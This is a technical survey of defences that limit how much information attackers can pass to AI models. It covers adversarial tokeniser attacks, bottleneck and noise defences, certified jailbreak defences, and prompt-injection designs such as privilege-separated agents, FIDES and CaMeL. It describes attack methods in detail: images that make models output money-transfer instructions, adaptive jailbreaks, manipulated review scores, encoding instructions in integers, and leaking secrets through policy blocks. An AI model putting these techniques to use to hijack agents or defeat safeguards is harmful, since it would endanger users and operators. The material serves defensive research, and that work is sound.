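For comparison, the text attack GCG, using 20 tokens, succeeded on 63.8% of the requests. Circuit Breakers, a defence that trains a model to disrupt its own harmful outputs, reduced the image attacks' success rate to between 0% and 3.8%, even with the substitutes in place. It doesn't narrow the channel, but it often made the model produce gibberish.

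### Attacks on discrete image tokenisers

Bhagwatkar and colleagues attacked tokenisers with even fewer tokens. FuseLIP, a model that matches images with text, uses TiTok to encode each image as 128 tokens. UniTok represents each image position using eight codebooks of 4,096 entries each, and developers have also connected it to a language model.

They used two types of attack. The cheaper one targets only the tokeniser and pushes the encoder's output as far as possible from its clean value before any rounding takes place. Rounding can't block this gradient, because the calculation stops before it gets there. The more expensive attack works through the whole system, using the straight-through estimator to get past the rounding. The table gives average accuracy under the second type, before and after a round of adversarial training:

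| System | Tokeniser | Clean pictures | Up to 2/255 | Up to 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FuseLIP | Original | 77.3% | 4.0% | 0.6% |
| FuseLIP | Adversarially trained | 68.1% | 55.3% | 40.0% |
| UniTok, classifying pictures | Original | 84.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| UniTok, classifying pictures | Adversarially trained | 72.8% | 61.8% | 51.5% |
| UniTok with a language model, answering questions | Original | 66.9% | 10.0% | 6.4% |
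| UniTok with a language model, answering questions | Adversarially trained | 57.5% | 47.0% | 40.0% |

The original tokenisers gave almost no protection, even though TiTok's 1,664-bit channel is one of the narrowest built for general images. Most of these attacks only had to cause a wrong answer, which takes far fewer bits.

Attackers could also dictate content. With changes of up to 4/255, Bhagwatkar and colleagues made UniTok's language model caption a photograph of a pedestrian with an instruction to transfer money to account 123456789, and a picture of a tennis player with a warning to sell stocks. The study doesn't give a success rate for these selected examples, but they show that a payload as exact as an account number can pass through a finite codebook with enough capacity.

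The attack that uses less compute could also choose a caption, though less precisely. The attacker picked a second photograph and changed the first until its encoder outputs resembled those of the second. A picture of fruit then got a caption about a Samoyed dog in autumn leaves. This attack doesn't require access to the language model, so a developer who keeps the language model secret but uses a public tokeniser is still vulnerable.

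### More robustness at the same capacity

Bhagwatkar and colleagues' adversarial training changes the encoder but not the codebook, so the nominal capacity stays the same. They repeatedly altered pictures to push the encoder's output away from its original value, then adjusted the encoder to bring the output back. The training needs no labels or language model, and developers can put the new encoder straight into an existing system.

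FuseLIP's accuracy at 4/255 rose from 0.6% to 40.0% with no change in the number of bits. This is strong evidence that the encoder's sensitivity mattered much more than the width of the channel. It also shows that a codebook can help when the encoder responds only slightly to small changes in the picture, because its outputs then stay close to the same codebook entries and rounding erases the remaining differences.

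A count of changed tokens gives little support for this, because the lower-compute attack used for the count was evidently too weak to measure how stable the retrained encoder was. After training with large enough perturbations, that attack changed none of TiTok's 128 tokens on average. Yet with the same pixel budget, the attack through the whole system still lowered accuracy from 68.1% to 40.0%, which is impossible without changing tokens.

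The gain in robustness lowered accuracy on clean pictures, but developers can adjust this trade-off. Training FuseLIP's tokeniser with changes of up to 4/255 gave 74.6% accuracy on clean pictures and 27.0% under attack. Training with up to 12/255 gave the 68.1% and 40.0% in the table. Going to 16/255 added less than a point under attack and lowered accuracy on clean pictures by almost five more points.

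These gains are more credible than Q-MLLM's because the tests included an attack designed to get past the rounding. They are still upper estimates, since a better attack could lower them. Even the best version of FuseLIP gave the wrong answer most of the time at 4/255.

### What the JPEG results can establish

JPEG often looks like an excellent defence in tests where the attacker doesn't know about it. Li, Ren and Zhu (2026), in *Seeing No Evil*, optimised images to jailbreak Qwen-VL, an open vision-language model. They then altered the finished images in various ways before giving them to the model:

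| Change made to the finished attack image | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 92% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 6% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 6% |
| Slight blur | 9% |
| Shrinking by 10% and enlarging again | 10% |
| Brightness and contrast reduced by 10% | 16% |
| Brightness and contrast increased by 10% | 85% |
| Mild random noise | 91% |

An operator who compresses every uploaded image could therefore stop most ready-made attack images of this type at almost no cost. This is useful because many attackers reuse images or don't know how a service processes uploads.

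But the fall from 92% to 6% doesn't measure how much of the attacker's capacity JPEG removes. Reducing brightness and contrast by 10% destroys very little information, yet it cut success to 16%. Mild noise blurs every fine difference in the image, yet it barely changed the success rate. The attack images seem to have been tuned so closely to one exact version of the input that many harmless changes broke them.

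Li and colleagues didn't optimise new images with the compression in place, so their test can't show whether any images would survive it. Athalye and colleagues' results suggest that some would, at least for image classifiers. Varying the processing at random doesn't necessarily help. One of the 2018 defences resized each picture by a random amount and placed it at a random position in a larger frame. Under the best attack its designers tried, the classifier was still 32.8% accurate. Athalye and colleagues optimised their images to work on average across many random sizes and positions, and accuracy fell to zero.

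Compression also leaves room for a payload. Petrov and colleagues calculate that thousands of hidden bits can survive JPEG, and an attacker can still write instructions openly in the picture.

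## Does keeping less information, or adding noise, make a model robust?

Training models to keep less information about their input hasn't made them reliably robust. Adding random noise makes it possible to prove some robustness, but for images the proofs cover changes much smaller than attackers usually make.

### Training a model to discard information

Query transformers and codebooks limit a channel by design, whereas an information bottleneck relies on a penalty during training. Suppose a classifier has to name the animal in a photograph. Let X be the photograph, Y the correct name, and Z the internal representation from which the model computes its answer. Ideally, Z would contain whatever distinguishes a cat from a dog and nothing about the wallpaper. Training tries to minimise

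β I(X;Z) − I(Z;Y)

The first term penalises information about the photograph, and the second rewards information about the answer. A larger β means more compression, but some researchers write the objective as I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y), where a larger β means less compression.

Neither term can be calculated exactly for a large network. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, replaced both with bounds that can be calculated:

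1. An encoder turns the picture x into the mean and spread of a Gaussian distribution, p(z|x), and the model draws z from it at random.
2. A second network, q, predicts the label from z. The better it predicts, the higher the lower bound on I(Z;Y).
3. The training program compares p(z|x) with a reference distribution r(z), which is the same for every picture. The average difference between them is an upper bound on I(X;Z).

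The loss to minimise is then the average over the training pictures of

−log q(y|z) + β KL( p(z|x) ‖ r(z) )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another and is zero if they are identical.

Alemi and colleagues expected this to help against attacks because each picture corresponds to a cloud of possible values of z instead of a single point. A small change to the picture moves the cloud slightly, and the randomness should hide the difference.

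### Early gains and stronger attacks

The first results on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, were promising. With the bottleneck, Z held about 45 bits about each picture, compared with over 10,000 without the penalty, and accuracy was slightly higher (80.1% versus 78.9%). Alemi and colleagues then altered 30 pictures to make the model label them "soccer ball". The attack succeeded on all 30 with an ordinary network but on only 17 with the bottleneck network, where it also needed changes almost seven times as large.

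However, the attack still made the bottleneck model mislabel all 30 pictures. A 45-bit channel can't prevent this, because it takes only about 10 bits to name one of 1,000 classes. Any bottleneck that lets the model answer correctly also has room for an attacker to select a wrong answer.

Compression may not have caused the gains. Alemi and colleagues found that models trained on handwritten digits with almost no penalty on information also showed "a surprising level of adversarial robustness" to one attack. They attributed this to the mathematical form of the classifier.

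*CEB Improves Model Robustness* (Fischer and Alemi, 2020) tested a variant called the conditional entropy bottleneck (CEB), which penalises only the information about the picture that the label doesn't provide. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, CEB models were 93.9% to 95.1% accurate on clean pictures, compared with 87.3% for a well-known adversarially trained network. Many also did better than that network under attack, although they had never trained on attacked pictures.

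One comparison looks suspicious in hindsight. Under an attack that limited the total size of the change to the input, an ordinary network without a bottleneck was 66% accurate, while the adversarially trained network was 45.7% accurate. Fischer and Alemi concluded that adversarial training had failed to carry over to a new type of attack. But the attack may also have been too weak to find the ordinary network's errors.

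*The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck* (2020) argues that blocked gradients didn't cause the robustness, because attacks made on other models were even less effective than direct ones. This rules out only one warning sign of blocked gradients, since pictures optimised on another model may fail because they don't suit the target.

In *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*, Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues (2021) tested both kinds of bottleneck with stronger attacks. On handwritten digits, they first used a one-step attack that could change each pixel by half its range. That is enough to turn every picture plain grey, which should reduce accuracy to 10%, the level of random guessing. Some bottleneck models stayed above 10%, so the attack was missing changes that would have worked. The researchers then used a 40-step attack with a smaller limit on pixel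 changes, and accuracy fell to zero when they restarted it from enough random points.

Korshunova and colleagues combined several attacks at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Ordinary networks classified none of the attacked images correctly, and the best CEB model classified 15.8% correctly. Results varied widely between models that differed only in their random starting weights. Plots showed that the best model's loss was almost flat around a test picture, which gives a gradient attack little information about how to change the picture. The researchers concluded that earlier work had overestimated the robustness of bottleneck models, and that their own tests didn't settle whether bottlenecks give any benefit.

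### Few bits can still be fragile

Mutual information doesn't take distance into account. Compare two representations of a picture that each hold 1 bit:

- Z is 1 if the picture is brighter than average.
- Z is 1 if the sum of all its colour values is odd.

An attacker usually has to change many pixels to flip the first, but can always flip the second by changing one colour value by one step. If both values of Z are equally common, I(X;Z) is 1 bit in both cases, so training based only on the number of bits does not favour the first.

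Korshunova and colleagues constructed a problem in which the solution that keeps the least information is also robust. Each example has two numbers and belongs to one of two classes. The first number can be as large as 10 in either direction, and its sign always gives the class. The second is never larger than 1 in either direction, and its sign is right 90% of the time. The model needs only one bit, the sign of the first number. Yet the trained bottleneck model also used the second number, so an attacker could cause errors by shifting that number by 1. The researchers could not tell whether the training procedure or the approximate objective caused this.

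An unusual picture can also carry far more information than the average. Suppose the encoder always produces a spread of 1 and the reference is centred on zero with the same spread. The penalty for a picture is then half the squared length of its mean vector, in nats, so a length of 7.9 gives about 45 bits. If an attacker finds a picture whose mean vector is ten times as long, the penalty is about 4,500 bits. Training discourages such long vectors for ordinary pictures, but nothing limits their length when the model is in use. Fischer and Alemi also removed the noise after training, so it didn't restrict what an attacker could send through their finished models.

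A human-readable bottleneck has the same problem. Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, studied a bird classifier that scores 312 features, such as beak shape, and then chooses a species from those scores alone. On average, changing the scores by a total distance of 0.46 was enough to change the chosen species. Sridhar changed the scores directly, so the result doesn't show how much an attacker would have to change the pixels.

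Sridhar reports that a new training method increased the distance to over 4,200 with little loss of accuracy. The distance can't be that large for a working classifier. Each of the 312 scores lies between 0 and 1, so any two sets of scores, including those of birds of different species, are at most √312 ≈ 17.7 apart.

### What recent work finds

A 2022 paper, *Improving the Adversarial Robustness of NLP Models by Information Bottleneck*, placed a bottleneck after the language model BERT to filter out "non-robust features", patterns that help a model predict the right answer but that a tiny change to the input can reverse. Experiments on face recognition suggest that training a model to keep less information can have the opposite effect.

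*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (Torp, Smith and Breuer, 2026) examined methods meant to stop attackers from reconstructing a network's training pictures. One method, MID, penalises mutual information between the pictures and the network's internal features, and another, BiDO, penalises a different measure of statistical dependence. The researchers attacked the networks with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. With perturbations of about 8/255, accuracy was at most 0.4% for every network, defended or not.

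They then reduced the budget enough for the networks to get some answers right. At 0.0005 of the full range, both methods did worse than no defence in all four combinations of network and dataset. In one combination, accuracy was 89.9% without a defence, 84.7% with BiDO and 77.0% with MID. At 0.0025, five of the eight defended networks did worse than the undefended ones and three did better. Both budgets are smaller than one brightness step in an ordinary image file, so these tests show how sensitive the networks are but don't represent realistic attacks.

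Some of the defended networks were also less accurate on clean pictures, which explains part of the gap. The methods also often failed to reduce information. The standard BiDO network, for example, scored slightly higher than the undefended one on the measure that BiDO is meant to lower. So these results are stronger evidence against the training methods than against keeping less information.

Bottleneck training gives better results when developers combine it with adversarial training. In *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation*, Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on attacked pictures while having it imitate two larger networks, one of which had also learned from attacked pictures. On CIFAR-10, the small network was 84.0% accurate on clean pictures and 51.9% accurate under AutoAttack.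 An earlier version that imitated only the adversarially trained network scored 83.3% and 51.8%.

This is far better than Korshunova and colleagues' 15.8%, but the bottleneck probably accounts for little of the improvement. The method replaces the compression term with the difference between the small network's features and those of its two teachers, and it never calculates mutual information. Takahashi and colleagues themselves cite research attributing the robustness of such methods to adversarial training.

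### Masking parts of a prompt

IBProtector, introduced in *Protecting Your LLMs with Information Bottleneck* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), applies the idea to text prompts. A small language model gives each token in a prompt a probability of being kept. The defence replaces the tokens it drops with full stops and passes the result to the main model. Training rewards the small model for keeping the tokens the main model needs to give the expected answer, which is a refusal if the request is harmful. It also penalises probabilities that differ from a target, normally 50%.

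The table shows how often GCG's suffixes and PAIR's reworded requests succeeded against Vicuna-13B and Llama 2 7B. SmoothLLM, an earlier defence, changes random characters in several copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote. In the adaptive test, PAIR revised each prompt against the defended model for up to 20 rounds.

| Model and attack | No defence | SmoothLLM | IBProtector |
|---|---|---|---|
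| Vicuna, GCG | 82.5% | 24.2% | 1.7% |
| Vicuna, PAIR | 87.5% | 68.3% | 19.2% |
| Vicuna, adaptive PAIR | 92% | 96% | 52% |
| Llama 2, GCG | 27.5% | 4.2% | 0.8% |
| Llama 2, PAIR | 67.5% | 43.3% | 16.7% |
| Llama 2, adaptive PAIR | 52% | 52% | 36% |

With IBProtector, successful attacks on Vicuna took about 16 rounds on average instead of 6. The defense had almost no effect on ordinary questions. Vicuna answered 96.5% of them, compared with 97.8% without it. But an attacker who used PAIR, which revises the prompt without using gradients, still succeeded about half the time on Vicuna. Liu and colleagues didn't report a gradient attack through the small model, although they had trained it with the straight-through estimator, which an attacker could also use.

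The defence works mainly by making a harmful request easier to recognise. Liu and colleagues say that it only highlights the informative parts of the prompt and that the main model has to refuse the request. The unmasked half of a 200-token prompt can still carry about 1,560 bits, five times as much as a GCG suffix. Masking more of the prompt made attacks succeed less often, but the model also answered fewer ordinary questions.

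### How noise limits an attacker

Noise can provide a guarantee if the system adds it every time it runs and the attacker can't predict it. Suppose the system adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Let δ be the attacker's change to the picture, and ‖δ‖ its L2 length, the square root of the sum of all squared changes. The divergence between the noisy clean picture and the noisy attacked picture is exactly

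‖δ‖² / (2σ²) nats

By the data processing inequality, anything the model computes from the noisy picture can differ by at most this much. The limit applies to any behaviour, including a language model's choice to write a particular command.

For example, with σ = 0.5, a change of length 0.5 gives 0.5 nats. If the model writes a certain command 1% of the time on the clean picture, then under this bound the attack can raise the rate to at most 22%. A calculation that uses the exact shape of Gaussian noise lowers the limit to 9%.

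The same formula limits how much information an attacker can inject. If every permitted change has length at most R, contamination is at most R²/(2σ²) nats. This follows from the inequality behind the variational bottleneck, with the distribution of the clean picture plus noise as the reference.

A change of 8/255 in every value of a 224 × 224 colour image has length

(8/255) × √150,528 ≈ 12.2

With noise of σ = 0.5, the limit is about 296 nats, or 427 bits. Without noise, the nominal capacity at the same budget is about 615,000 bits. Noise can reduce the limit more than a thousandfold, to the equivalent of about 27 text tokens. But 427 bits is still enough to select any behaviour the model already has, or to specify an account number.

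If the model sees several copies of the picture with fresh noise in each, the limit grows in proportion to the number of copies, because averaging them removes some of the noise. The figure of 427 bits also assumes that the attacker can make only small changes to the picture. If the attacker supplies the whole picture, the same method gives a limit of about 109,000 bits, which is too high to rule out a page of written instructions.

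### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing uses noise to prove that a classifier's answer won't change. The system makes many noisy copies of a picture, classifies each one, and returns the most common answer. Let p_A be the probability of the most common class and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The answer then stays the same for every change with an L2 length below

R = (σ/2) × [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ]

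Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For 0.99 it gives 2.33, and for 0.01 it gives −2.33. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and all other classes together at 0.01, the radius is

R = 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33) ≈ 1.16

The proof uses the classifier that would be easiest to attack, which for noise of this shape divides all possible pictures with a flat boundary. The attacker moves straight towards that boundary. If the classifier gives the right answer on 99% of noisy copies, the picture lies 2.33 standard deviations from the boundary, or 1.16 when σ is 0.5. At the boundary, the two answers are equally likely. No other classifier with the same probabilities can be easier to change, so the result holds however the network works and however well the attacker searches.

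A radius of 1.16 is less than a tenth of the 12.2 that an attacker can reach by changing every value by 8/255, or 8 brightness steps. It covers a change of 8 steps in up to about 1,370 of the 150,528 values, or a full-range change to one colour of one pixel, but not a change of one step in every value, which has length 1.52.

The table shows how the two limits depend on the noise. The certified radius applies only if the classifier still gives the same answer on 99% of copies, which becomes harder as the noise increases.

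| Noise σ | Most bits an attacker can inject at 8/255, one noisy copy | Certified L2 radius | Largest certified change if every value moves equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | about 42,700 | 0.12 | 0.08 steps of 255 |
| 0.25 | about 1,710 | 0.58 | 0.38 steps |
| 0.5 | about 427 | 1.16 | 0.76 steps |
| 1.0 | about 107 | 2.33 | 1.53 steps |

To certify a length of 12.2 at the same 99%, σ would have to be about 5.2. Noise that strong, about five times the difference between black and white, would leave little of the picture.

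The system also has to estimate p_A by running the model. To be 99.9% confident that p_A is at least 0.99, it has to run the model on 688 noisy copies and get the same answer every time. This may be practical for a small classifier, but it takes a lot of compute for a large vision-language model. The vote also requires a short list of possible answers. Two freely written replies are rarely identical, so the system would have to sort them into categories first, such as "refused" and "complied".

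Noise can stop attacks that the proof doesn't cover. When Li and colleagues added noise to their finished jailbreak images for Qwen-VL, σ = 0.02 left the success rate at 91%, but σ = 0.05 reduced it to 19%. Those images weren't optimised to survive noise, but an attacker who knew about the noise could optimise them over many random samples of it, as Athalye and colleagues did against random resizing.

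### Certificates for inserted text

Gaussian noise doesn't suit text, because there is nothing between one token and the next. SmoothLLM changes random characters instead. Its guarantee gives the probability that the defence works with N copies as

Σ C(N,t) αᵗ (1−α)^(N−t), summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N

Here α is the probability that the random changes disable the attack in one copy, and C(N,t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With 10 copies, the formula gives 99.4% when α is 0.8 and 15% when α is 0.3.

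This is a weaker kind of guarantee than randomised smoothing gives for images, because α depends on the attack. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) explains that the proof assumes the attack is a suffix that stops working once a certain number of its characters change. A defender can't check this assumption for an attack nobody has written yet.

The assumption fits GCG well. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that SmoothLLM reduced GCG's success rate to below 1%, and that a version of GCG adapted to the defence did no better. PAIR's success rate fell by only half on Vicuna and GPT-4. Liu and colleagues' adaptive PAIR attack succeeded slightly more often with SmoothLLM than without it.

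Erase-and-check gives a firmer guarantee against extra text of limited length. Suppose the defender wants to cover suffixes of up to 20 tokens:

1. A safety filter checks the full prompt.
2. The system removes the last token and checks the rest, then removes the last two, and so on up to 20.
3. If the filter flags any version as harmful, the system rejects the prompt.

If an attacker adds a suffix of at most 20 tokens to a harmful request, one of the versions is the original request, so the system catches the attack whenever the filter would catch that request alone. Pratap and colleagues give certified detection rates of 92% and 99% for the method's two filters.

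The proof covers all of the roughly 2³¹² possible 20-token suffixes with 21 checks, so an attacker can't find an exception by searching. The method doesn't narrow the channel to the main model, which receives the full prompt if the system accepts it.

Covering other positions takes many more checks. In a 100-token prompt, covering a block of up to 20 extra tokens at any position takes 1,811 checks. If the extra tokens can be scattered, allowing for just three takes 166,751 checks.

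More checks also cause more false alarms, because a single mistaken flag rejects the prompt. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts and its mistakes were independent, 21 checks would reject 19% of harmless prompts. The true figure should be lower because the versions are so similar that the mistakes tend to overlap. Still, *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) reports that erase-and-check made the protected system much less helpful. In the paper's adaptive PAIR tests, attacks succeeded 2% to 12% of the time against erase-and-check and 8% to 60% of the time against SmoothLLM.

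The paper also proposes a smoothing defence with a guarantee. It tests the defence only with an adaptive PAIR attack, on the grounds that gradient attacks can't be adapted to a defence without usable gradients. That assumption is risky, because attackers have succeeded against quantisation defences by substituting approximate gradients.

Limiting extra text doesn't help if the attack has no extra text to remove. Pratap and colleagues collected 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources, many of them written as role-play or hypothetical scenarios, and used them to test six defences on six open models. Changing how many tokens erase-and-check removed had no effect on the attacks' success rate, and random character changes sometimes increased it. The attacker in these tests didn't adapt to any of the defences.

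Prompt injection adds a further difficulty because the inserted instruction may be harmless in itself. "Forward the March invoice to this address" is a normal request when it comes from the user. A filter that looks for harmful text is unlikely to flag it in a web page, however many versions of the page it checks.

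## What can an attacker still do when only numbers and fixed choices may pass?

An attacker can still choose the permitted value that suits them best. Suppose one model reads untrusted text and passes only numbers and fixed choices to a second model, which can take actions. The attacker can no longer write instructions to the second model, but can still give it a false product rating or the wrong location for a bug. The harm depends on what the second model does with each value.

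### One model reads and another acts

The design comes from operating systems. Jacob and colleagues recount that in 2003 Provos, Friedl and Honeyman split a program into a privileged parent process, which could use sensitive functions, and unprivileged child processes, which had to go through a restricted interface. An intruder who took over a child process could make only the requests that the interface allowed.

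Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, applied the idea to language models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools, and the designer assumes that it may start obeying an attacker at any moment. An ordinary program, the controller, passes messages between them. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the system works like this:

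1. The privileged model asks for the email. The controller fetches it, stores the text in a variable called $VAR1, and tells the privileged model only the variable's name.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of $VAR1. The controller gives the text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as $VAR2.
3. The privileged model writes a reply that contains the name $VAR2, and the controller fills in the summary when it shows the reply to the user.

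The privileged model never reads the email or the summary. Willison allowed one exception, for when the quarantined model sorts text into fixed categories and the controller checks that its output is one of them.

Willison also called the solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and one programming mistake could let untrusted text reach the privileged model. An attacker can also use the summary to trick the user directly, for example into pasting private data into a website.

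If the privileged model sees only variable names, it can't base a decision on what a document says. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (2025) worked through ten applications, looking for designs that resist prompt injection without restricting the agent too much. Jacob and colleagues, who first posted their paper in September 2025, built on Willison's exception. In their design, type-directed privilege separation, the quarantined agent fills in a form called a handoff, and the privileged agent reads it. The form may contain four types of value:

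| Type | Permitted values | Reason for considering it safe |
|---|---|---|
| Integer | Whole numbers | An instruction needs at least some free text |
| Float | Decimal numbers | It is purely numeric |
| Boolean | True or false | It is equivalent to choosing 0 or 1 |
| Enum | One item from a fixed list | The designer has checked every item in advance |

A handoff can combine several values, including short lists. The quarantined agent can also store free text in variables that the privileged agent can move but not read.

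### Three agents with restricted handoffs

Jacob and colleagues built a defended and an undefended version of three agents.

The shopping agent looks for products in a simulated store with about 1.2 million items. In the defended version, the quarantined agent reads each review separately and returns two integers from 0 to 10, which rate how strongly the review supports the product and how relevant the review is. The privileged agent uses the median of each score and the number of reviews. The attacker adds text to one review of the right product, warning that the product is illegal.

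The calendar agent arranges meetings by email. Its quarantined agent turns the other person's emails into a list of time slots and a description of the meeting, which the privileged agent can't read. The attacker asks for the user's calendar, including private notes.

The bug-fixing agent works from a bug report that anyone could have written. The quarantined agent picks one of 52 bug categories and one of three sizes of fix, then lists suspicious regions of code. For each region it gives a file number, a first and last line, and one of eight roles. A planner sees these answers and a clean copy of the code, but not the bug report, and writes three plans. A judge that has read the bug report chooses one plan and returns only its number. The attacker asks for an unrelated file with a particular name.

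| Agent | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping (GPT-4o) | 31.7% | 0% | 21.8% | 22.4% |
| Calendar (GPT-4o) | 63.0% | 0% | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| Bug fixing (GPT-5.2) | 98.9% | 0% | 68.3% | 45.0% |

A simple lemma by Alpay and Alpay explains why the bug-fixing attack failed every time. If a defence removes a string from everything the model receives, the string can appear in the output only if the model happens to generate it. The handoff can't carry the attacker's file name, and the privileged agent is very unlikely to generate that name by chance.

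The zeros don't apply to an attacker who knows the design, because Jacob and colleagues used the same injected text against both versions of each agent. Against the defended shopping agent, such an attacker would try to change the scores instead of writing commands that the privileged agent never receives.

### The shopping agent in bits

Each score has 11 possible values, so a review's two scores have 11 × 11 = 121 combinations:

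log₂ 121 ≈ 6.9 bits per review

10 × 6.9 ≈ 69 bits for ten reviews

This is about as much information as four text tokens. If ordinary code calculates the medians, even less reaches the privileged model. With ten reviews, the median is halfway between the fifth and sixth scores, so it has 21 possible values from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.5. Two medians have 441 combinations, or 8.8 bits, and the number of reviews adds a little more.

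The median matters for another reason. Suppose every honest review of a bad product gets a support score of 2, and every fake review gets a 10:

| Fake reviews out of ten | Median support score |
|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 6 |
| 6 to 10 | 10 |

With four fake reviews, an attacker can put up to 28 bits into the handoffs without changing this score. With six, they can give the product a perfect score. A single fake review would have changed an average, so the way the score is calculated protects the user more here than the limit on bits does.

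This protection depends on the quarantined agent reading each review separately. If it read all ten together, a single injected review might determine every score.

For a given request and product page, a developer could test the agent on all 441 pairs of medians and would find that it is likely to buy a product when both scores are 10. Buying is the right behavior when the reviews are honest, so the developer can't block scores of 10 without making the agent less useful. Jacob and colleagues exclude misleading data from their threat model but acknowledge that it can still do harm.

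The 69 bits also cover only the reviews. The privileged agent reads the rest of the product page, including the description, as ordinary text. Jacob and colleagues treat reviewers, but not sellers, as untrusted. In a marketplace open to any seller, the description would give an attacker an unrestricted channel.

### Numbers that carry text or point to it

An integer can carry an instruction if its range is large enough, because computers already store text as numbers. In the common ASCII code, "HI" is 72 followed by 73, or 18,505 as a single integer. An integer of 1,000 digits can carry about 3,322 bits, as much as 213 text tokens. A standard 64-bit decimal number has room for up to eight characters, and a list of 100 integers from 0 to 255 has room for 100. Jacob and colleagues say integers can't contain instructions because an instruction needs free text, but this is true of a score from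 0 to 10, not of integers in general.

For an attack encoded in numbers to work, the privileged model would have to recognise the code and obey the decoded message. A more capable model may be more likely to do so. Jacob and colleagues limit the length of lists to prevent such attacks, but their definition of an integer sets no maximum size, so a single large number could still contain an encoded message. A designer can close this gap by giving every number a range.

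Even with fixed ranges, capacity adds up. A shopping agent that compares 20 products with ten reviews each receives up to 176 bits in medians. The handoff from a bug report is larger. Suppose a repository has 4,096 files of 1,000 lines each, and the designer allows up to five code regions:

| Part of the handoff | Combinations | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Bug category and size of fix | 52 × 3 | 7.3 |
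| One code region: file, role, first and last line | 4,096 × 8 × 500,500 | 33.9 |
| Whole handoff with five regions | | about 177 |

No developer could test all 2¹⁷⁷ handoffs.

An attacker can also use these numbers to direct where the privileged agent looks. If the attacker has added a comment to one of the 4,096 files, 34 bits are enough to send the agent to its exact lines, which the agent then reads as ordinary text. Jacob and colleagues assume that the repository is clean, which may not hold for a project that accepts code from strangers. Even in a clean repository, an attacker could use a false report to label a correct security check as a bug, and the agent might then weaken the check.

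The calendar agent has a similar weakness. The privileged agent can't read the meeting description during the negotiation, but it copies the description into the user's calendar, which it can read. If it checks the calendar when arranging the next meeting, it may read the attacker's full text. The tests wouldn't have revealed this unless they reused the same calendar. The agent needs a record of who wrote the description, but the calendar entry may not preserve one.

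### Tracking where data came from

Several systems attach such a record to every piece of data. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe one called FIDES. It labels data as trusted or untrusted, and also records who may read it. The labels work in three steps:

1. A tool labels the data it returns. The text of an email from a stranger, for example, is untrusted.
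2. Anything that a model produces from several inputs gets the strictest of their labels, so one untrusted input makes the whole output untrusted.
3. Before each tool call, ordinary code compares the labels with a policy. A typical policy blocks payments if untrusted data influenced the decision to pay.

FIDES keeps untrusted data in variables, as Willison proposed. The model that plans the agent's actions can query a quarantined model about the contents and specify the type of answer. FIDES adds the type to the answer's label and ranks types by capacity. A Boolean ranks below a choice from a list, which ranks below free text. A policy can then let an untrusted Boolean influence an important action, because a Boolean carries at most 1 bit.

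In one of Costa and colleagues' examples, the user asks the agent to create a calendar event if any of three emails requests a meeting. The quarantined model answers yes or no, and the planner uses the answer to decide whether to create the event. A second query extracts the details, which go straight to the calendar tool. The 1-bit limit therefore applies only to the decision to create an event. An attacker who gets a "yes" can also choose the date, the description and the people to invite.

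The labels don't record the total number of bits passed either. When FIDES combines two pieces of data, it keeps the higher-ranking of the two types, so two Booleans together still have the type "Boolean". After 100 yes-or-no questions about an attacker's document, the planner may have received 100 bits without any change in the label. To enforce a limit on the total, the system would have to count the bits from each source.

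Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. After they removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent using GPT-4o. FIDES reduced this to 21 without policy checks and to zero with them. But they left Booleans and other restricted answers out of this test because few tasks needed them, so the result is evidence for the labels and policies but not for the 1-bit exception.

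The approach has reached commercial software. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced the release of FIDES in the company's Agent Framework. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes experimental support in GitHub's command-line coding assistant, which treats data from public repositories as untrusted and data from private ones as trusted. That rule is easy to apply, but if an employee pastes a customer's message into a private repository, the assistant will treat the message as trusted.

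### Plans written in advance

In CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, the privileged model writes a complete program before it sees any untrusted data. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks policies before tool calls. Untrusted data can still determine which branch of the program runs, but can't add a new branch (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026).

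How much this limit restricts an attacker depends on the program. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks. In one task, the user tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. CaMeL's planner sometimes wrote a loop with a branch for every tool, so the file's contents could determine which tools ran. With policy checks turned off, two attacks succeeded even though the attacker only selected existing branches, because those branches covered everything the agent could do.

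Garby and colleagues also found that CaMeL can leak secrets one bit at a time. Whether a policy check blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, and the surrounding software may try again after a block. An attacker who can keep triggering attempts and see the outcomes could learn a ten-digit account number in 34 tries.

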